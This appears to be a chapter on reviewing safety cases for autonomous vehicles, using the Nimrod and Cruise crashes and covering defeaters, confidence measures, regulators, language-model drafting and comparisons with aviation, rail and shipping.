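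## Reviewing a safety case

The people who write a safety case usually want the vehicle on the road. A reviewer has to judge their argument impartially, often with less time and information than the writers had. Reviewers may work for the manufacturer, a regulator or an outside firm.

### Five checks, in order

It makes sense to start by looking for losses the safety case leaves out, because good evidence about other losses cannot make up for one that nobody considered. Before reading the maker's list of losses, a reviewer can write a short list of possible losses and the people who could suffer them. Comparing the lists could quickly show that the maker did not consider, for example, a patient in a delayed ambulance, which would be much harder to notice while reading 300 pages about pedestrians.

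The reviewer next examines the definition of risk. They need to know whether the maker's risk limit applies to all hazards together or to each one separately, and whether it protects every group of road users or only road users on average.

Each claim should be one that evidence could prove false. No incident could disprove "The car responds appropriately to emergency vehicles", because the maker can always call the response appropriate. A testable version is "The car clears the lane within ten seconds of hearing a siren, in at least 99% of encounters". The reviewer can ask what observation would make the maker withdraw each claim, and if the maker has no answer, the claim is not yet worth testing.

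Then the reviewer checks whether the evidence comes from the software now in the cars and, if it doesn't, whether the maker has argued that the old results still apply. The type of evidence matters too. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) describes approaches that developers of autonomous vehicles commonly use, including field testing, simulation and conformance to a standard that was not written for autonomy. A genuine certificate of conformance to such a standard may provide no evidence about what the car does without a driver.

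Finally, the reviewer asks who would benefit from the conclusion being accepted, who wrote the case, who paid for the tests and whose launch date depends on them. A motive doesn't prove the case wrong, but it suggests where results may be missing. A detector that passes 95% of varied tests has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row. If a maker reports 100 passes and no failures, either the detector is much better than that or somebody left out tests, so the reviewer should ask for the full log.

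A safety case is easier to review if its main argument is short. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument contains only claims that bear directly on the causes of a hazard. Reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the testers' skill, go into a confidence argument, and a third argument covers the running of the service. A reviewer can then trace a hazard to its remedy without reading through training records.

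### The Nimrod and the search for support

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

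The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a failure at every stage. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fatal one, and did not tell its customer how many there were. A Ministry of Defence team later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports. Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

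In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally. The people who wrote them argued that a machine was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them shorter, written in-house and renamed "risk cases".

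Leveson, whose accident model puts constraints at the centre of safety, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who argue for a conclusion tend to look for support and overlook contrary evidence, which is known as *confirmation bias*. According to Hawkins, she also criticises teams for writing the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer change the design much, and for treating it as paperwork.

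The criticism that safety cases come too late is partly about bad practice, since a team can start its safety case on the first day. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject the idea that teams only ever write safety cases at the end, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. Leveson's alternative, designing safety in from the start, does not remove this bias, because an engineer who believes in a design can overlook its hazards whether or not anyone asks for a safety argument. In a mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes*, an engineer with experience of a railway safety case agreed with Leveson about the bias but thought it was common to every form of regulation.

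### Writing down the doubts

One remedy is to make authors record the reasons their claims might be false. These are the "defeaters" from the cloudburst example. Suppose a maker claims that its car never moves while somebody is underneath it, and cites 200 tests with dummies. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the car drove off with a dummy under it. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all 200 dummies lay where the sensors could see them. The claim may still be true in that case, but the tests don't show it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) uses this distinction and notes that engineers often deal with such doubts only implicitly.

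Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for defeaters systematic in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing existing methods struggle with autonomous systems that use machine learning. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an author using their method first builds the positive argument, then tries to defeat it and resolve each defeater, and finally lists the remaining doubts, which somebody has to accept. The author can also write a "counter-case", a full argument that the claim is false, which for the car might argue that it will eventually drive over somebody it has already hit.

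In Hawkins's method, the team challenges the safety case while writing it. Each time the team breaks a claim into narrower ones, it must look for weaknesses and deal with them before going further. An independent reviewer then examines the result.

A team that assumes its vehicle is safe can also write weak defeaters and answer them easily. The record is more useful if outsiders can add doubts that the team cannot close alone. QinetiQ's conduct shows that using a separate company as the assessor is not enough. The assessor also needs the complete hazard log, time to read it and a fee that does not depend on the findings. Haddon-Cave quotes a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that projects often have people who can build a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge one.

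### Putting a number on confidence

Regulators want to know how much confidence a safety case deserves. One proposal is to count the defeaters, which are doubts about the case, so a team that has found 40 and resolved 39 writes 39|40. The count doesn't show how serious the remaining doubt is, and it might be that the car cannot detect a person underneath it. Nor does it show how thoroughly the team looked, since a team that thinks of only four doubts and answers them all can write 4|4. Counting is still useful when many problems remain unresolved. Anyone who had seen that 40% of the Nimrod aircraft's hazards were still open would have had good reason not to sign its safety case.

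An assessor can also give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to be true, and the assessor is 95% sure of each. The chance that all 20 are true is 36% if the claims are independent, but 95% if they are either all true or all false. The assessor rarely knows which figure is closer to the truth, and neither allows for a claim that nobody thought to include.

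*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, found little evidence that any of the techniques it reviewed would give trustworthy results in practice, and it constructed examples in which they gave implausible ones. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities for parts of an argument but hold that no single measurement can express confidence in the whole. An assessor should probably treat an overall confidence percentage as a summary of somebody's opinion.

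### Whether reviews and defeaters work

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases make systems safer, let alone that defeaters or independent assessors do. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, call the evidence poor. The main study of whether safety cases are effective, by Rinehart and colleagues, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no company will develop the same vehicle both with and without one to compare the results.

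The remaining evidence is mostly anecdotal. The railway engineer in the mailing-list thread described a three-year, 50-person project that used its safety case to keep track of open hazards as staff came and went. That is a real benefit, but a good database might have provided it too. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the notation changes the structure of an argument, a much narrower question than whether the argument protects anybody.

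In a more useful and fairly cheap experiment, researchers could plant 20 faults in a realistic safety case, give it to two groups of reviewers and ask only one group to write defeaters. If that group found 14 faults and the other found eight, regulators would have a reason to require the method. Habli and colleagues point out that most safety activities have never been properly tested either, so the weak evidence is not a reason to abandon safety cases.

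### The Cruise crash under review

At 9.29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next few seconds from investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

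| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 before | She crosses the robotaxi's lane. The car speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned software predicts that she will be gone in time |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| 2.0 before | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| 0.78 before | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly |
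| 0.25 before | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software mistakes this for a side impact |
| 1.78 after | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | The car sets off towards the kerb |
| Within 5 after | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because her trapped body made a wheel slip. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the dragging came from functional insufficiencies.

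Suppose Cruise's safety case had claimed that the car reduces risk by pulling over after a collision. That claim depends on a narrower one, that the car has located everyone nearby before it moves, and the narrower claim failed. A reviewer could have undercut it from the design alone, because the car's body blocked its lidar sensors' view of the area close to the bumper. One test with a dummy under the car might have rebutted it.

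Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. But a reviewer could have found the hazard by asking where a person might be after the car had hit them, since an obvious answer is under the car. The reviewer did not need to predict that another vehicle, the Nissan, would throw somebody into the robotaxi's path, which may have been hard to foresee.

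A wider definition of loss would not have exposed this fault. The woman's injuries count as harm under ISO 26262, and all the standards would have classed the dragging as a loss. Counting blocked streets as losses might have made things worse, since Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the decision to have the car pull over so quickly. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he notes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Waiting would block little traffic. If a fleet had 20 collisions a month and each car stayed put for two minutes, it would block lanes for a total of 40 minutes a month across the whole city.

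Safety constraints would have helped more. One could forbid the car to move after hitting something until a person confirms that nobody is underneath. This rule does not depend on an estimate of how often people end up there. A constraint to obey traffic law would have exposed an earlier and much more common fault. California requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but this car more than doubled its speed. Robotaxis meet people in crosswalks every day, so a reviewer could have found this behaviour in ordinary driving logs. At 10 mph, the car would have taken about 1.5 seconds instead of 0.8 to cover the last 21.5 feet.

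A careful team could have imposed both rules under the old definitions. The new definitions would have made the rules harder to leave out, but only if someone had thought to list them.

### How authorities assess a case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) evaluates the substance of each safety case and may hire outside experts, according to Inside Global Tech. When companies worried that these experts would see their secrets, the department replied that contracts would require the experts to keep them confidential. For a testing permit, the department must approve an application that is "sufficient", but it decides what counts as sufficient. Before allowing commercial deployment, it must give public notice and find that the maker's testing rules out an unreasonable risk.

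Using outside experts seems sensible, since few state officials can judge a neural network. But confidentiality prevents other engineers from spotting gaps the department has missed. Because makers submit a description of their safety case and not all the evidence, reviewers may never see a failed test.

The Cruise crash shows how much an authority can depend on the company's own account. Cruise met the DMV the day after the crash. The DMV says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging and that the department learned of it later from another agency. According to Koopman, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company spoke to regulators and the media. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. An assessor should therefore ask for original video and logs, including those from the minutes after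 a crash, not just a summary.

Under the UN regulation, a national approval authority, or a technical service it appoints, assesses the manufacturer's safety case and can run its own tests. Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a single review, whether thorough or careless, can serve dozens of countries. A manufacturer may therefore prefer to apply where it expects the least demanding review. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no federal authority approves them before sale.

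The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found in his Nimrod review. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* warns people who write military safety cases about the same pitfalls.

### Safety cases written by language models

Researchers have begun using language models for parts of this work. In a 2025 experiment cited in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), they tried generating a safety case for Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. *LLMs as Judges* itself concerns the automatic review of finished cases. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses models to search for defeaters, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) deals with sorting the useful ones from the rest. An industrial trial in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) covers compliance with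 the EU's cybersecurity law, not vehicle safety.

Experiments like these evaluate documents, so they cannot show whether a machine-drafted case makes a vehicle safer. The earlier experiments also used GPT-4 and similar models, which are much weaker than current ones, so their results probably understate how well a model can now write.

Better writing could make the reviewer's job harder. A language model told to support a claim will usually find plausible support. This is the bias that Leveson criticises, but the model works faster and can produce far more text. At 20 pages an hour, a reviewer needs 15 hours to read a 300-page case and 150 hours to read a 3,000-page one.

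Searching for defeaters looks like a better use of the technology, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. If a model proposes 200 defeaters and 180 are worthless, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each will find 20 real problems in about 17 hours. The model that searches for defeaters should preferably not be the one that drafted the case, since it may miss the same problems in both tasks.

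Slides published by the research network SoS-VO (2025) distinguish producing documents from understanding the system, and raise the question of whether inspectors have enough time to do a credible job even now. Habli and colleagues raise the related concern about automation in general that safety cases may work mainly because writing them forces engineers to understand their system, and software that does the writing could remove that benefit. A reviewer can check the engineers' understanding by asking them to explain, without the document, what the car will do after it hits somebody and why.

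## Doing the same work for aircraft, trains and ships

Airliners usually have no safety case. Aircraft makers instead show that they have met a long list of requirements. Railways have required formal safety cases for decades, and ships have just gained a voluntary code that specifies much of the same content under other names. Apart from automatic metros, all three still generally have a person in charge, which has kept the old definitions in place.

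### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion limit

Designers of large passenger aircraft classify failures by how severe their effects would be. Each class sets a limit on how often such a failure may happen and determines how strictly programmers must work under DO-178C, the airborne software standard published in 2011.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
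| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | One in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people on board, or a large loss of safety margin | One in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or a much higher workload for the crew | One in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin | One in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |

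Regulators derived aviation's strictest limit, one catastrophic failure of each kind per billion flight hours, from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each a hundredth of the total. Aviation therefore rates hazards one at a time, as ISO 26262 does, but its limit already accounts for their combined risk. That allowance fails if a learned system adds 1,000 new ways to crash. If each just met the limit, together they would cause ten times as many accidents as regulators intended to allow.

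These classes cover near misses as well as injuries, since a fault that only overloads the pilots can be "Major". They don't cover a breakdown that blocks an airport's only runway but hurts nobody. Part of the scale also depends on the pilots' workload, so it would lose its meaning in an aircraft without a crew, as controllability does in an empty car.

Nobody can show a failure rate of one in a billion hours by flying, because it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups. Software has no comparable failure rate, so DO-178C requires disciplined development, in which programmers must trace every requirement to code and every piece of code to a requirement.

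At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the engines may reverse only when the aircraft is on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled a lever, three tests are enough. This kind of test can be ineffective for a neural network because the network's program is mostly multiplication and addition, with hardly any decisions. Processing a single picture might run every line of the program without showing which other pictures the network would misread.

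Civil aviation spreads the safety argument over several documents. The manufacturer agrees a certification plan with the authority, analyses failures in a system safety assessment and reports on the software separately. It never has to argue that following the software standard, DO-178C, makes software safe enough. That works while everyone trusts the standard, but it leaves the safety argument incomplete when the standard doesn't suit the software.

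### What aviation has done about learned software

SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European standards body, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, is a gap analysis explaining why engineers cannot rely on existing standards for AI. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls requirements-driven certification unsuitable for systems built from data.

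The committee's standard for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the committee met that date, so applicants should check for a published version before relying on the draft. According to EUROCAE, an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, was not due until June 2027.

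The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by its relationship to the person using it. Level 0 AI processes information without any link to a decision, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under their oversight, and level 3 may operate with little or no human intervention. A finalist in a competition the agency held in September 2026 is a typical level 1 system. It helps a crew compare options, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

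EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people or works with them (levels 1 and 2). Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded, according to AVweb. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 appears only in a draft guidance paper from June 2026, which EASA says opens the way to operations where the person is remote or absent.

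This guidance centres on *learning assurance*, EASA's counterpart to the discipline of DO-178C. Like York's AMLAS method, it requires developers to justify their data and test the model on new inputs. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the aircraft's operation into an operational design domain (ODD) for the network. For example, a team might know that its aircraft will land at dusk but not how many pictures of runways at dusk it needs.

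EASA expects its rules to maintain the current level of safety and does not propose redefining risk. That seems reasonable up to level 2, because a pilot can still handle many surprises. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little. Level 3 will be harder than driverless cars in one respect, because a car that leaves its ODD can stop, while an airliner has to keep flying until it can land.

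### Trains and the formal safety case

The usual railway definition of an accident is an unintended event that results in death, injury, environmental damage or the loss of a system or service. A train that blocks a tunnel for six hours can therefore count as an accident even if nobody is hurt. Koopman and Widen's broad definition of loss would change little here.

EN 50129, the European standard for the safety of signalling electronics, requires a safety case to have six parts: a definition of the system, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. The technical safety report contains most of the argument about failures. It also lists the conditions users must meet, such as a maximum temperature in the equipment cabinet.

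The part on related safety cases lets suppliers reuse their work. A signalling firm can write one safety case for its product, and the builder of each new line can cite that case and show that the line meets its conditions. In much the same way, car suppliers could keep their existing certificates under broader definitions.

A railway safety case shows that a system meets its specified safety requirements, which is already close to Koopman and Widen's idea of meeting constraints. Both approaches have the same weakness, because somebody first has to specify the right requirements or constraints.

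EU rules allow three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. A team can follow a recognised code of practice, compare its system with a similar *reference system*, or estimate the risk explicitly. The comparison method is related to the French GAMAB principle. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in service, and its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings must be similar to those of the new system. For explicit estimates, the rules set design targets. A technical failure that could directly kill many people may happen at most once in a billion operating hours, and one that could kill a very small number may happen at most once in 10 million.

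Automatic metros are well suited to comparison with an existing system. If a city extends a driverless line with the same trains, signalling, fences and platform doors, the team can take the existing line as its reference and analyse only the differences, such as a steeper slope. The software doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, because the barriers are there to keep them out.

On an ordinary railway line, the driver watches for level crossings, fallen trees, cattle and trespassers. Driverless trains on these lines need obstacle detection, which usually uses machine learning. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) described safety in complex scenarios on unrestricted track as still unsolved in general. The paper comes from safe.trAIn, a German project that is building a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train.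 In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), Hunter, McDermid and Burton develop a method for light rail such as Berlin's S-Bahn, but the train they analyse is hypothetical, which limits what they can test.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that the railway standards alone are not enough to certify an obstacle detector that uses a neural network. Signalling engineers often use a "two-out-of-two" design, in which two channels must agree or the system goes to a safe state. EN 50129 accepts this as protection against random hardware faults, but it does not cover a network that misreads a scene while its hardware works perfectly. For example, the network might recognise only one of two similar vehicles on a level crossing as an obstacle. The paper therefore turns to UL 4600, which accounts for systematic failures of this kind.

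The same paper calculates that driverless freight trains could be safe enough with cameras alone if they combined at least three independent detection modules. But fog could blind all three at once, just as heavy spray could blind a car's three sensors.

Rail engineers have also borrowed the ODD from cars. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) cites a German specification from May 2025 for defining railway ODDs. Metro builders had less need for an ODD because fencing off the track already limited much of what a train could encounter.

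### Ships and the new international code

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, called the MASS Code (for "maritime autonomous surface ships"). It covers only cargo ships. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), countries will try the code out, and the IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would come into force on 1 January 2032.

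The code's full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It defines hazards as situations that could threaten human life, health, property or the environment, so an oil spill counts even if the whole crew is safe. A ship's response to trouble must avoid harming the marine environment, and any swerve to avoid a collision must not create an intolerable risk to it. But the code has no scale for comparing losses, so designers must work out with the authority that approves the ship whether, for example, a tanker should hit an empty fishing boat or run onto a reef if it can't avoid both.

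The code also defines acceptable risk by comparison, requiring the ship to be as safe as people would expect a conventional ship to be. It gives no accident rate and doesn't specify whether to compare with an average ship or a well-run one. The company seeking approval has to agree the criteria with the flag state, the country that registers the ship. Owners can choose their flag, so they might look for a country that accepts less demanding criteria. The code limits this a little, because a certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new country must satisfy itself that the ship complies before issuing another.

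The company writes a *concept of operations*, which describes what the ship will do and under what limits, a risk assessment, a test plan and an analysis of where the ship departs from existing rules. Before final approval, it also submits a summary of why the ship's solutions are equivalent to those on a conventional ship. No single document is called a safety case. STPA, the hazard analysis based on Leveson's accident model, is one of the suggested methods for the risk assessment. Simulation may support the full-scale tests but not replace them.

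The code treats the limits of operation more carefully than most road rules do. Each system has its own ODD, and the ship as a whole has an *operational envelope*. If salt spray covers a camera, the camera system has left its ODD, but the ship can continue in a "degraded state" if its radar is enough for the conditions. If fog then closes in and the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a planned *fallback state*, for example by slowing down and anchoring away from the shipping lane. If the fallback fails, the ship follows a contingency plan, such as calling a tug.

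Every system should also be able to detect whether it is still within its ODD, which California's list of safety case elements for cars does not spell out. A ship in a fallback state must not create an intolerable risk, so stopping in a busy channel would not automatically count as a successful fallback. However, the code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which doesn't help determine which risks are intolerable.

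IMO's code requires every ship to have a human master at all times, which avoids much of the problem of the missing driver. The master may be ashore if nobody is on board. Crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over from the software. Having a master settles who is responsible, but a master ashore depends on a data link. The code therefore requires backup connections in proportion to the risk, and a fallback state for when the link becomes too poor.

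A ship's master must help people in distress at sea, a duty with no counterpart in the safety standards for cars. A crewless ship needs a plan for doing this. People in distress must be able to use its rescue equipment without a crew, and the ship must shelter them and let them talk to the remote centre. A ship that sails past a life raft has not created the danger, so an analysis of the ship's own hazards could easily omit this duty. The duty is a clear example of a safety constraint in Koopman and Widen's sense.

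The code's chapter on software does not treat machine learning separately. It calls for every software decision to be transparent and explainable, which is hard to demonstrate for a neural network. Classification societies, which inspect ships against technical rules, have started to provide more detailed guidance. A guidance note by Bureau Veritas (2025) recommends ways to assess machine-learned systems, but it does not cover how they fit into the larger systems that are usually involved in a collision.

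The code is stricter about changes after approval than California's list, which omits new software. If an update changes the concept of operations, the company must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. Even adding a second ship to a remote centre approved for one may require a review.

### One detector in a car, a train and a ship

Suppose a company sells a camera with a trained network that spots people, vehicles and boats up to 300 metres away. It permanently overlooks one object in 1,000. The figures below are invented, except for the stopping distances, which are typical for the car and the train. The ship is 100 metres long, and its distances are the longest that IMO's manoeuvring standards would allow.

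| | Car in a city | Train on an open line | Coastal cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 km/h | 100 km/h | 12 knots (22 km/h) |
| Distance needed | 31 m to stop on a wet road | 580 m to stop | Up to 1,500 m to stop or 450 m to turn |
| Something in the way | Every 10 hours | Every 2,000 hours | Every 5,000 hours, counting only what radar misses |
| Detector overlooks it | Every 10,000 hours | Every 2 million hours | Every 5 million hours |
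| Losses besides injury | Damage, blocked streets | Derailment, a closed line | Sinking, an oil spill |
| Response to thick fog | Leave the traffic lane and stop | Slow down or stop, with signals protecting the train | Enter a fallback state |
| Main argument | Safety case under UL 4600 | EN 50129 safety case, with UL 4600 for the network | Risk assessment and proof of equivalence |

A range of 300 metres is ample for the car. The train would still be travelling at about 70 km/h when it hit something first seen at that distance, so it would have to run at 70 km/h or less, or carry longer-range sensors. The ship might not be able to stop or even turn in time, so its designers would have to rely mainly on radar and use the camera at low speed near harbours.

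The vehicles rank differently by miss rate. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would miss something in its way three or four times a day, so the company could not use this detector without other sensors. For a train, one miss in 2 million hours is still five times the rate the EU design target allows for failures that could kill a very small number of people.

A train that fails on an explicit estimate could still pass if the team compares it with one that has a driver. A driver travelling at 100 km/h who first sees somebody 400 metres ahead cannot stop in time either. The driver can only sound the horn and brake to reduce the speed of the impact, so a modest detector might do as well. A reviewer should ask why the team chose its method, and whether a person at the controls counts as a similar system.

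The ship's team has no numerical target. To set one, it would need to know how often lookouts on conventional ships miss a kayak, and it may find no good data. The detector, which misses one kayak in 1,000, is ten times better than lookouts if they miss one in 100, but five times worse if they miss one in 5,000.

Most of the evidence for the network would not transfer. Pictures of people on pavements show little about how well it detects somebody lying across a rail or a swimmer whose head appears between waves. The company could reuse its evidence about how it writes and tests software, but each team would have to derive its data requirements from its own hazards.

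### Which definitions carry over

The broad definition of loss carries over most easily, because railways and shipping already used most of it. Civil aviation's definition is narrower, though its severity classes do include a lost safety margin even if nobody is hurt.

Safety constraints also carry over. Sailors must follow the collision regulations and rescue strangers, whatever the statistical risk. Like the rules for careful driving, the collision regulations leave room for judgment, since they require the precautions of ordinary good seamanship. Designers of autonomous ships will have as much trouble turning that standard into software as car makers have with negligence. Safety engineering throughout a vehicle's life is even less controversial, because aircraft and ships already need regular inspections and approval for changes for as long as they operate.

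A safety case that extends beyond the intended environment is useful wherever a vehicle can leave that environment with nobody in charge. It adds little for a fenced metro but matters a great deal for a train on an open line or an aircraft at EASA's level 3. Ships are in between, because the master remains responsible but may be far away when the data link fails.

Limits on shifting risk from one group to another matter mainly on roads. In a closed metro, the people at risk are mostly passengers, who also get the benefit. The limits still apply to people at level crossings and to kayakers, who gain little from a crewless train or ship. But with only a few such ships in service, it would take many years to tell from accident records whether kayakers had become less safe, so shipping authorities would have to set rules for how ships behave around small boats and test ships against them.

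Two of Koopman and Widen's concerns apply almost entirely to public streets. One is obstruction of the emergency services, which share the road with other traffic. The other is the promise to beat the average human driver, which leads car makers to base their safety arguments on total deaths. Airlines and railways already have so few deaths per journey that there is little room to improve on the average, and their regulators set limits for individual failures instead.
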